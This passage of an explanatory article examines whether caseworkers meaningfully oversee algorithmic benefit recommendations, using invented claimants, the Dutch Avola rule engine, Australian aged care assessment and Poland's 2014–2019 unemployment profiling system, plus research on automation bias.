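# Nominal and Substantive Human Oversight of Algorithmic Recommendations in Public Benefit Systems

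## How an automated recommendation becomes a benefit decision

In human oversight of algorithmic recommendations in public benefit systems, software proposes a decision about a person who claims state support, and an official remains responsible for the decision. Welfare ministries, municipalities and employment offices use such software to work out who qualifies for a benefit, how much a person receives, whose claim needs a fraud check and what help a jobseeker gets. The software's recommendation may be a category, a score or a ready-made decision. The official who handles the case is the caseworker, although local job titles vary (assessor, counsellor, benefits officer). Agencies often point to the caseworker as the safeguard against the software's mistakes. How well that safeguard works depends on what the caseworker can know and do when handling the case, and on what happened to the case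 beforehand.

### The path of a claim

This section uses an invented claimant, Nadia, to illustrate the stages. She is 52, has lost her warehouse job and applies to her municipality for income support. She still earns 400 euros a month from cleaning, which is below the household income limit of 1,500 euros. Her adult son, who earns 1,900 euros, moved out in March, but the population register still lists him at her address.

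The case begins when Nadia fills in a form and the software fetches the rest of her data from government databases. In other schemes, an official collects the data face to face. Australian aged care assessors, according to My Aged Care's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), enter answers through a web portal, through an app that uploads them later, or from a paper copy. For Nadia, the software then adds 400 and 1,900 and compares the total with the limit. The caseworker's screen shows the recommendation "not eligible", which is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

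At the review stage, the caseworker can accept the recommendation or override it by making a different decision. Some researchers call an override a "deviation". The override rate is the share of recommendations that caseworkers override. A corrective override is one that departs from a wrong recommendation, as when the caseworker phones Nadia, learns about the son and grants the benefit. The caseworker might instead confirm the refusal even though Nadia's own form names only one resident. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means relying on an automated recommendation even when other information shows it is wrong.

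The municipality then sends Nadia a letter with its decision, which she can appeal. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) explain in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, that due process in the United States generally entitles a claimant to notice, reasons and a hearing before a human officer. They are sceptical about how well this works. Few claimants have a lawyer, and hearing officers often defer to the system, or have no other criteria to use because the software's criteria have replaced the older ones.

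Nadia's story resembles a scenario about a real tool, Avola, in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026). Avola is a rule engine, a program that applies written legal rules to a claimant's data, and caseworkers in a Dutch city consult it when they decide on welfare eligibility. The researchers mapped the system with eight people from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups. In their scenario, a database check fails because a record is out of date, the caseworker trusts Avola's output, and an eligible person loses a benefit. They present this as a hazard and do not report that it happened. According to the city's public register of algorithms, caseworkers have the final say, but one participant noted that the register cannot show the conditions they work in. Caseworkers may be short of time, and they may have to justify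 each departure from Avola's output in writing for quality assurance staff to check.

### What agencies use the software for

Eligibility tools range from a city's rule engine to national vetting systems. South Africa introduced automated vetting for its Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020. The High Court later found the system unconstitutional and invalid, and the government has appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

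Other tools set an amount of money or care. In Australia, assessors interview an older person at home and record mobility, cognition, daily living and wider circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool. The tool scores the answers and applies rules that place the person in one of eight funding classes, as Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes.

In fraud and error work, the system recommends checks rather than payments. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review. The department told IBTimes UK that staff will make all the decisions (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). Employment offices use profiling, which sorts claimants into groups by a calculated score that determines what support or checks they receive. Poland profiled unemployed people this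 way from 2014 to 2019. Child protection agencies use similar scores outside the benefit system. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares one of them, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, with benefit systems such as Michigan's MiDAS, which falsely accused tens of thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud.

Some of these systems add up points from a fixed table, while others use machine learning to derive weights from past cases. HelloCare (2025) reports that Australia's health department insists its tool is a rule-based process, not artificial intelligence. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban treat both kinds together because a programmer can mistranslate a rule into code just as a model can learn a bad pattern, either system can run on faulty data, and both remove the person who might have noticed that a case was unusual. Errors in either kind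 also spread further than one official's mistakes would, and claimants find them harder to trace and contest. They acknowledge the opposing view that automated eligibility rules have their own uses and problems and deserve separate treatment.

For the caseworker's review, it still makes sense to group rule-based tools with statistical models. A caseworker can recompute the result of a published points table by hand, but simple rules don't guarantee openness. In October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian government agencies, described the aged care tool as a "technological black box", according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Caseworkers may even trust a rule engine more than a statistical model. De Troya and colleagues suggest that caseworkers may see Avola as simply carrying out the law,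 and so as free of the data problems that people associate with machine learning.

Both techniques also shift discretion, an official's freedom to choose among the decisions the rules allow. Dedyaev draws here on two older works. Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that front-line officials make social policy in practice, through the attention and leniency they give each person. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in 2002 that computerisation moves this power to the people who design the system. A front-line official can soften a rule for one claimant, but once the rule is coded, someone has to redesign the system to soften it.

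### Nominal and substantive oversight

Oversight is nominal when a human formally takes part in a decision but does not examine it or has little practical ability to change it. It is substantive when a human with authority, information and time examines the case and can detect and correct a wrong recommendation.

Authority to depart from the recommendation is the easiest to look up, because it is usually set out in a rule or manual. This authority can be full or partial. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban ask whether an official who reviews a level of care may replace it outright or only adjust it by a set margin, and whether the official must justify each change. A duty to give reasons leaves the authority formally intact but makes departing from the recommendation more work than agreeing with it.

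Relevant information includes more than the result. Nadia's caseworker can't spot the mistake from "household income 2,300 euros" alone, but a list of the household members next to Nadia's form would reveal it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that staff see the raw data a claimant submitted, the factors behind the output and their weights, and the system's known bugs and common failures.

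How long a caseworker can spend on each file depends on staffing. A caseworker with forty files in an eight-hour day has twelve minutes for each, barely enough for a phone call about a son's address. Agencies often buy the software because they are short of staff, so caseworkers are pressed for time from the start. In Australia, about 113,150 people were waiting for an aged care assessment in October 2025, for 53.5 days on average, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that staff numbers should grow with the number of algorithmic decisions, and they concede that the cost of proper oversight will probably offset some of the hoped-for savings.

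A caseworker with full authority, access to the file and enough time may still miss an error, so having a real chance of detecting errors is a separate test. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban review research showing that people struggle to judge the accuracy of algorithmic advice even after training. The difficulty also depends on the type of recommendation. A single document can prove that a refusal based on an outdated address is wrong. A fraud score of 70 per cent is harder to fault, because finding that one claimant with that score is honest does not show that the score was miscalculated. To detect such errors, someone has to compare many scores with the findings of later investigations.

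*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list. It argues that four conditions are each necessary, and together sufficient, for a person to oversee a system effectively: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to influence the system, and corresponds to authority. Epistemic access is knowledge of the system, the situation and the possible interventions, so it covers information. Self-control includes staying attentive, which is difficult without enough time. Fitting intentions, meaning the will to do the job properly, have no direct counterpart in the four tests, and that gap matters where managers reward speed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that interface designers cannot prevent bad intentions but can make good ones more likely by making the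 work satisfying. Sterz and colleagues also note that the same oversight may be effective in one context and not in another. A quick look may be enough before sending a reminder letter but far too little before stopping someone's income.

### Acting before or after the recommendation

A human can affect the outcome at two points. Input-stage intervention is human judgement that shapes the data or the assessment before the software produces a recommendation or before the caseworker sees it. Examples include correcting the son's address on the day Nadia applies and writing down an independent assessment of her case before looking at the recommendation. Output-stage intervention means accepting or changing a recommendation the software has already produced.

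Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, following work by the scholar Ben Green, describe three forms of human involvement in a single decision. In the first, the official reviews a finished output and keeps or changes it, as Nadia's caseworker does. In the second, the official makes the decision and uses the output as one aid among several. Nadia's caseworker would then interview her, read her papers and give the software's result whatever weight it seemed to deserve. In the third, the official supplies input and the system makes the final determination. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say that existing research does not settle which techniques suit benefits work. They favour a wider approach that also involves claimants and staff in deciding whether and how to use a system.

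In Australian aged care, assessors moved from reviewing an automated tool's outputs to supplying its inputs. HelloCare reports that guidance from May 2025 allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's result. That permission ended on 1 November 2025, although a Senate inquiry heard that the decision to remove it was made before the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Healthed mentions a small set of pre-defined exceptions, but the Ombudsman reads current law as giving assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, even when they judge a result clinically inappropriate.

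Assessors still influence the result, since the tool works from their answers. *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, a sharply critical article in The Medical Republic, reports that the department attributes wrong results to what assessors enter. But if the scoring rules misjudge a certain condition, the tool can produce the wrong class even when the assessor answers every question correctly. Nobody knows how often that happens. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, but did not test whether its clinical results were correct. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

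### A necessary step or a supervisor

The phrase "human in the loop" can describe the assessor who types in answers, the caseworker who signs, or the manager who could intervene but rarely does. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose distinguishing these roles by how the person causally affects the decision. They call a human constitutive, or "in the loop", if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, and corrective, or "on the loop", if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them.

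A gate and a switch differ in what happens when the official does nothing. If Nadia's refusal takes effect only after the caseworker signs, the caseworker is a gate, and an unsigned file stays pending. If the software sends the refusal after five days unless someone objects, the caseworker is a switch, and an unread file becomes a refusal. A mandatory signature remains a gate however routine it has become, which is why Baum and Laux do not count rubber-stamping as oversight. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the process and able to intervene to reduce risks substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" on every file is necessary to the process but does not oversee it. The Australian assessor, who is needed to produce the result but cannot change it, is an even clearer example.

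Baum and Laux call corrective work synchronous, asynchronous or anticipatory, depending on when it happens. In synchronous work, a supervisor may stop a refusal before it goes out. In asynchronous work, a supervisor may review last month's refusals and have the rules changed. This helps the people already refused only if someone reopens their cases. In anticipatory work, managers can set limits in advance, for instance by barring the software from recommending refusal when two databases disagree about an address.

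In many benefit offices, the person who must sign the decision is also the only one in a position to notice an error. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but warn that someone who helps run a process loses distance from it. Long use of the software can also change how caseworkers judge, until they see claimants through its categories and have little independent view left to check it against. Baum and Laux suggest adding an overseer elsewhere in the organisation who looks at patterns across cases, and designing the software to show where the caseworker's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

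Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban show why the wider view matters with the example of a system that regularly underestimates the home care that people with cerebral palsy need. They say senior staff should repair the system rather than leave front-line staff to correct it one person at a time. That requires someone to count the errors. De Troya and colleagues read the fundamental rights assessment for Avola in the Dutch city. Its answer to the question about error metrics was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

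## Profiling the unemployed in Poland, 2014 to 2019

Between 2014 and 2019, job centres across Poland sorted every registered unemployed person into one of three groups, called assistance profiles. Software calculated the profile from a questionnaire, and a caseworker, officially called a client counsellor, could accept or change it. The profile determined which training, subsidies and other support the person could apply for. Poland's labour ministry counted how often caseworkers overrode the software, whereas the Dutch city that uses Avola has no figure for its errors. Sociologists also studied the interviews that supplied the data, so the Polish system provides evidence about intervention at both the input and the output.

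Before the reform, caseworkers chose whom to help from priority groups defined in law, such as single parents and the long-term unemployed. Critics said this left too much room for arbitrary choices, and they complained of "creaming", or giving scarce places to the people most likely to find work. The ministry promised that profiling would replace the subjective judgement of staff with one national standard. It also had another motive, according to unofficial information reported in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021). Job centres were short of staff and programme funding, and officials wanted to identify people who they thought had registered only for the free health insurance that comes with unemployed status.

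### From 24 answers to a profile

The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from the job centre's records: age, sex, education, work experience, foreign languages, length of unemployment, disability, and whether the person had refused job offers or missed appointments. The caseworker filled in the other sixteen during an interview, choosing from a fixed list of answers to each question.

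Each answer carried 0 to 8 points, and a higher total meant a lower "employment potential". According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person*, people with a total of up to 22 went into the first profile, those above 22 and up to 59 went into the second, and those above 59 went into the third, with a maximum of 155. Only a man could score 0, because the software added a point for being a woman.

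Many of the points depended on claimants' attitudes. When asked why they had registered, claimants scored 0 for wanting help finding work, 4 for wanting health insurance and 8 for wanting a pre-retirement benefit. Saying that nothing made work attractive, not even the income, added 8 points. The ministry kept the questions and the points secret from claimants. The online magazine *Dziennik Internautów* published a leaked questionnaire in 2014. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, then sued the ministry to obtain the scoring rules and won in April 2016.

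Once researchers had the rules, they could examine what the points measured. The Polish designers had tried to measure a hidden trait with two parts, distance from the labour market and readiness to work. Profiling tools elsewhere usually predict whether a person will still be out of work after a set period, which statisticians can check against what happens. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the Polish designers had adjusted the points to raise Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely a set of answers vary together. On the readiness scale, they raised it from 0.395 to above 0.7. A high alpha doesn't show that the answers have anything to do with finding a job, and some of the resulting points look odd. Speaking no foreign language counted for 7 points against a person, while being out of work for between one and two years counted for only 2.

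The designers also decided in advance how large each profile should be. In one version of the formula they aimed for 20 per cent of people in the first profile, 60 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third, and in another they aimed for 15, 70 and 15. The actual shares between 2015 and 2019 were about 2 per cent in the first profile, 63 to 68 per cent in the second and 29 to 35 per cent in the third.

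The ministry had not defined any outcome that would show whether a profile or a caseworker who disagreed with it was right. This made errors very hard to identify, and even a careful reviewer could not be sure that an override corrected one.

### What each profile meant for support

People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help, including vocational training, apprenticeships, subsidised jobs and grants to start a business. The first profile was for people the ministry expected to find work easily, so it mainly gave access to job placement. Job centres could offer these people training or a business grant in "justified" cases.

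People assigned to the third profile could not join any of the regular programmes. The law provided outsourced services and two types of optional programme instead, but job centres seldom offered them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that these barriers may have affected between 300,000 and 400,000 people a year.

The third profile had one advantage. People in it kept free health insurance without having to look for work or take part in programmes, whereas people in the second profile could lose their registration if they refused to cooperate. Some people who were too ill to work, or who only wanted the insurance, may have preferred the third profile. Whether a change of profile helped or harmed someone therefore depended on what that person needed.

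The profile also affected how much attention people received. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, which draws on interviews with job centre staff and unemployed people, reports that caseworkers met some people in the second profile every week and some in the third only twice a year. One caseworker called it "a big plus" that she did not have to take care of the third group and had more time for people she could help.

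Job centres also had a financial reason for creaming, or favouring the people who were easiest to place in work. Centres with better results received extra funds, which they could pay out as staff bonuses. One senior manager told caseworkers to use the exception for "justified" cases to give training to motivated people from the first profile, because this would improve the office's employment figures. The manager called it picking raisins. Profiling was supposed to stop creaming, but the practice continued after the software had assigned people to profiles.

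### Overriding the result

Officially, the software only made a recommendation. In the explanatory note to its bill to end profiling, the government called the questionnaire an auxiliary tool and said that the caseworker made the final decision. The caseworker's role also mattered legally because, until 24 May 2018, Polish data protection law barred final decisions about a person based solely on computer processing of personal data, as the Polish article *Profilowanie pomocy dla bezrobotnych* explains. The law made exceptions for some contracts and for cases where other legislation protected the person's interests.

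Caseworkers had to type a justification only when they overrode a result by selecting a different profile. The software displayed a highlighted warning that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system".

Caseworkers changed 0.58 per cent of profiles in the first half-year, but 49.3 per cent of caseworkers changed at least one. Both figures are possible because caseloads were large. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each caseworker, so 0.58 per cent amounts to one or two people per caseload. In almost a third of job centres, nobody changed a single profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues conclude that the system worked almost like fully automated decision-making in those months. They think overrides probably became more common later, though the rate stayed below 4 per cent.

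Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute the reluctance partly to the justification, which took time to write and which the ministry could inspect. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In many offices the software's result was final, while in others caseworkers treated it as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) includes such pressures in a general framework in *How Context Matters*.

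The ministry's manual allowed caseworkers to override a profile when they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and "his answers". A caseworker might, for example, doubt a man who said he was eager to work but seemed uninterested. This advice directed suspicion at the claimant. It did not help caseworkers spot badly chosen questions or scores that made no sense, the faults researchers later found in the tool.

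The ministry also took the low number of overrides as a sign that the tool worked. The tool's developers never ran a standard test of whether it measured employment potential. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, the developers reasoned that it must be working because its results had not provoked mass opposition among job centre staff. They proposed to rely on caseworkers' intuition and treat each override as a sign of a faulty measurement. But the ministry's own reports acknowledged that caseworkers avoided overrides. If they did so because of the paperwork or the on-screen warning, the low number of overrides was weak evidence that the scores were good.

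The ministry tried to make it easier for caseworkers to disagree with the software by adding a list of ready-made justifications. It also used the overrides it had collected as one reason for redrawing the boundaries between profiles. Officials considered reprogramming the software to predict when a caseworker would override it and assign the other profile itself, but their reports do not indicate that they did.

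In 2019 the researchers surveyed one caseworker at each of 190 job centres, a representative sample, and asked what they did when a result seemed wrong. Eighteen per cent said they always changed it, 40 per cent usually changed it, 9 per cent changed it about half the time, 24 per cent usually left it alone and 9 per cent never changed it. So a third said they usually or always kept results they doubted. The 58 per cent who said they usually or always changed such results may have overstated how often they did, since nobody compared the answers with the logs. Caseworkers also had to know enough about a person to notice that a result might be wrong.

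### The interview behind the score

Caseworkers had little time for each profiling interview. One understaffed job centre estimated that an interview took about seven minutes and that it handled 60 to 70 people a day. The national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds for each of the sixteen questions. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took at most four minutes, or 15 seconds per question. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska infer from these times that caseworkers skipped some questions.

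Many profiling interviews also took place in open-plan rooms or shared offices, although the rules required confidentiality. Some people did not realise they were being profiled. One unemployed interviewee, who never learned which profile they had been given, said the caseworker had simply started asking questions. Nobody could refuse profiling without losing unemployed status.

The ministry advised caseworkers to hide the list of possible answers so that people could not choose answers to get the support they wanted. The questions therefore sounded open-ended. For instance, a caseworker would ask what the person was able or ready to do to improve their chances of finding work. The hidden options included moving house, commuting for more than an hour and a half each way, working part-time, going abroad and working without a contract. Someone who would take a part-time job might not think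 to mention it.

To get a useful answer, caseworkers had to explain the question or suggest possible answers. An experienced caseworker told the researchers that "here we need to steer" the conversation. Others just read the questions aloud. In the 2019 survey by Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, 82 per cent of caseworkers said they reworded questions in at least half of their interviews, and 62 per cent said they changed the order of the questions that often. Two people in the same situation could therefore have different answers on file because one caseworker had explained more than another.

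Sometimes a caseworker did not ask a question because the answer seemed obvious. If the record showed that a woman had turned down several job offers, for example, the caseworker might conclude that she lacked motivation. She may have had good reasons for refusing, or her circumstances may have changed since. But she could not see or correct the answer the caseworker ticked, and she could not appeal against the profile.

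Conditional answers caused another difficulty. A man might say he would commute for three hours a day if the pay was good enough. The caseworker had to decide on the spot whether that counted as being ready to commute.

The question about what made it hard to find work offered 22 options, including poor health, a lack of experience and too much competition, but not homelessness or a criminal record, although people had mentioned both when the ministry tested the questionnaire. There was no "other" option, probably because the software could not have processed it. In the 2019 survey, 61 per cent of caseworkers said that in at least half of their interviews they met situations the options did not cover.

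Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found three ways that caseworkers dealt with homelessness, which was not on the list of options. Some picked whichever option seemed closest. One caseworker chose "too much competition" if she thought employers were put off only by the missing address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if she thought the problem was personal hygiene. Others kept asking questions until they found a difficulty that was on the list, such as poor health or a lack of conviction about the need to work. The third approach was to make sure that a homeless person was placed in the third profile whatever the score.

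These approaches differ in how much they reveal about the person. Asking further questions could bring out a real health problem, but it could also lead to the answer about lacking conviction, which carried 8 points. Picking the nearest option relied on the caseworker's impression. Placing every homeless person in the third profile was in effect a private rule that denied them training regardless of what they could do. If the score pointed to a different profile, this last approach would have required an override, so it was the only one likely to leave a record. The interviews come from a handful of job centres, so they show that caseworkers did these things but not how often.

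### How one answer could change the profile

Halina is an invented claimant whose case shows how much could depend on a single choice in the interview. She is 56, lives in a remote village and has been out of work for two and a half years. The points in the table come from the real questionnaire.

| Answer on file | Filled in by | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | Software | 1 |
| Aged 50 or over | Software | 5 |
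| Lower-secondary education or less | Software | 8 |
| No foreign language | Software | 7 |
| Out of work for 24 months or longer | Software | 6 |
| Lives far from potential employers | Caseworker | 5 |
| Registered mainly for health insurance | Caseworker | 4 |
| Would not register if insured another way | Caseworker | 4 |
| Has not prepared a job application in the past month | Caseworker | 4 |
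| Has no chance alone, so the job centre should find her work | Caseworker | 7 |
| Only the income would make her take a job | Caseworker | 2 |
| Would work for the minimum wage under certain conditions | Caseworker | 1 |
| Cannot say when she could start | Caseworker | 8 |
| All other answers | Both | 0 |
| **Total** | | **62** |

Halina scores 27 points from the records alone, enough for the second profile. The interview adds 35, bringing her total to 62. Scores above 59 fall in the third profile, where she cannot apply for training.

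Suppose that, when the caseworker asked whether she expected to find a job soon, Halina said: "Nobody around here hires women my age. You would have to help me." The caseworker took this to mean that she had no chance and expected the job centre to find her work, which scores 7. Another caseworker might have heard a request for help and ticked "I have a chance of finding work, but I need support", which scores 0. Her total would then be 55, and she would be in the second profile. (The example simply adds up the points and leaves out the coefficients that the software applied to its distance and readiness subtotals.)

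The software would have recommended the second profile, and the second caseworker would have accepted it without having to write a justification or seeing a green warning. The ministry would have counted the case among the 99.4 per cent of results that caseworkers left unchanged. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes such practices as working around the algorithm without overtly correcting it.

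A tired or unsympathetic caseworker could equally make the opposite choice and turn 55 points into 62. An auditor who later opened the file would see only the ticked answer, not what Halina had said. The auditor could not tell whether the caseworker had understood her, misheard her or deliberately chosen the answer that led to the preferred profile.

Caseworkers therefore had far more influence over profiles than the override figures suggest. But influence is not the same as substantive oversight, since a caseworker who ticks sixteen answers in four minutes can change a person's access to support without looking into their situation.

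### The audit, the court ruling and abolition

By 2019, both job centres and state auditors had criticised the system. AlgorithmWatch reports that in an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80 per cent said it needed to change. The Supreme Audit Office, which reviews public spending, found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be assigned to the third profile. The auditors called their exclusion from most programmes "discriminating" and contrary to the right to equal treatment. They also concluded that the lack of help from job centres had entrenched unemployment in this group.

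The legal challenge had begun in 2016, when Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights, the national ombudsman, asked the Constitutional Tribunal to review the profiling rules (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich, 2016). The commissioner criticised the lack of any way to contest a profile, and also cited constitutional articles that protect private life and require an act of parliament to govern the collection of information about citizens. Parliament had created the three profiles by law, but had left the labour minister to specify in a regulation what data job centres would use to assign them.

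According to the English text of the judgment, *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, 2018), five judges of the Tribunal considered the application in a closed sitting on 6 June 2018. They agreed with the commissioner that the statute itself should have set out what information the profiling tool could use, and unanimously ruled that the provision leaving this to the minister was unconstitutional. They discontinued the rest of the case. In a separate decision, the Tribunal told both houses of parliament and the minister that they needed to close gaps in the law on the procedure for assigning profiles.

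The judges struck down profiling because the list of data was in a regulation rather than the statute, not because caseworkers seldom disagreed with the software or because the interviews were too short. In principle, parliament could have moved the list into the statute, and job centres could have gone on using the same questionnaire. The government decided to drop profiling instead. Flaszyńska (2020) gives the ruling as the main reason and an evaluation in job centres as another. The government's bill set December 2019 as the deadline for ending the system.

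## Why caseworkers confirm recommendations

Polish job centre staff were critical of the profiling software, yet they left more than 96 per cent of its results unchanged. Researchers have explained this kind of agreement in two main ways. Psychologists look at how people weigh advice from a machine, while sociologists look at how much time and information caseworkers have and what happens to them when they disagree. The remedy depends on the explanation, because training may help a caseworker who has not noticed an error but does little for one who has noticed it and has no time to act.

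### When agreement is the right answer

The simplest explanation is that caseworkers agree because the recommendation is correct. A tool that adds up income properly from up-to-date records will give the right answer in most cases, and a careful caseworker will confirm it.

It can even be reasonable to confirm a recommendation that seems wrong. Suppose the software is right about eligibility in 95 of 100 cases, a caseworker's hunch is right in 70 of 100, and the two make their mistakes independently. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 320 times. The software will be right in 285 of those and the caseworker in 35, so a caseworker who always defers to the software will be right in 89 per cent of the disagreements.

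This result reverses when the caseworker has good evidence. Suppose that Nadia, whose refusal was based on an outdated address for her son, shows her caseworker his new rental contract, and that such contracts are accurate in 99 of 100 cases. When such a contract conflicts with the software, the contract is right about five times out of six, so deferring to the software would be a mistake.

Caseworkers can weigh a recommendation only if they know roughly how often the software is wrong. Neither the Polish ministry nor the Dutch city that uses Avola could tell them this. It is therefore impossible to tell from a caseworker's agreement in a live system whether they checked the case, trusted the software or gave up. Experimenters avoid this problem by showing people recommendations that the experimenters know are wrong.

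### Automation bias and selective adherence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on the risks of AI, describes how automation bias can lead people to miss problems as well as to act on bad advice. A benefits caseworker might pay a claim with an obvious inconsistency because the fraud model did not flag it, or refuse an eligible applicant because the screen shows "not eligible".

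*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) explains such mistakes with four principles from research on survey coding, in which one person checks the category another has given to an answer. People try to save mental effort. They use shortcuts, such as judging a source by its first few answers. They go along with sources they like or think competent. They expect a system to follow some logic, so they look for a reason behind an output that is simply wrong.

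In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2022, public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people give algorithms this kind of special trust. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others read that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

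The second experiment, with 904 participants, produced the same result. The researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for what they call selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

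The researchers ran the third experiment with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. They again found no automation bias, and this time they found no selective adherence either. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Civil servants might also differ from the general public in other ways, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

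Participants did not trust a prediction more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, but they could still have followed bad advice from both. This limits what the results mean for oversight, because a caseworker who believes mistaken software as readily as a mistaken colleague won't catch the software's errors, even without a special bias towards machines.

Selective adherence would cause a different kind of harm, because unequal review by caseworkers could create a disparity that was absent from the tool's recommendations. For example, a tool might wrongly refuse benefits to 100 people from a majority group and 100 from a minority group. If caseworkers corrected 40 of the refusals in the majority group but only 20 in the minority group, 60 people in the majority group and 80 in the minority group would still go without benefits.

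In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen connect this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports a conclusion one already prefers. They note that it also affects people who know a subject well, so front-line officials might accept advice that matches their professional judgement and ignore advice that contradicts it. If so, experienced caseworkers would be poor at catching errors that look plausible to them.

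*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, found signs of the same problem in an experiment with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan twelve times, and earned money based on how one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task. One group had no AI advice, another had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a model that used both and strongly favoured men.

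The professionals were equally likely to follow either model, and their review did not prevent the discriminatory one from affecting their choices, even though they often rejected the advice. The neutral model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. According to a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases. That is low for a choice between two people, since someone who ignored the advice would match it about half the time. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) describes the participants as having "largely ignored AI advice", in line with their own discriminatory preferences.

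More recent experiments have measured automation bias in other settings, though none repeats the teacher study or tests benefit caseworkers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the military academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The balance between these two mistakes depends partly on how often the advice is correct, because people can wrongly reject only correct advice. Even so, the results suggest that people don't believe everything a computer tells them.

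The type of participant also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Many of the nine paid online workers to do tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies that found automation bias among experts doing familiar tasks had much weaker evidence of it. The survey also suggests that predictions encourage more reliance than other outputs because they are harder to check. If that is right, caseworkers would be more prone to automation bias when reviewing a predicted risk of long-term unemployment than when reviewing a calculation of household income.

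For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed front-line officials about how they used algorithmic tools. Most combined the tool's output with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Ignoring the tool was the next most common approach, and deferring to it was rare. But officials may not notice when they defer, or may not want to admit it.

One proposed remedy for automation bias is training in which caseworkers review cases with known errors and learn how the tool fails. There is little evidence that it works. In *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, published in The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe their own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably.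 But they measured this scepticism in a survey beforehand, so the result doesn't show that training can create it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend continuous training for benefits staff but acknowledge that nobody yet knows what it should contain. None of these works reports a trial of known-error training in a benefits office.

### Four kinds of pressure on the caseworker

Sztandar-Sztanderska argues that earlier research focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected the circumstances in which caseworkers review decisions. Her 2025 framework combines research on human–computer interaction and front-line officials, and groups the circumstances that shape oversight into policy, organisational, professional and technological factors. She applies it to the Polish profiling system.

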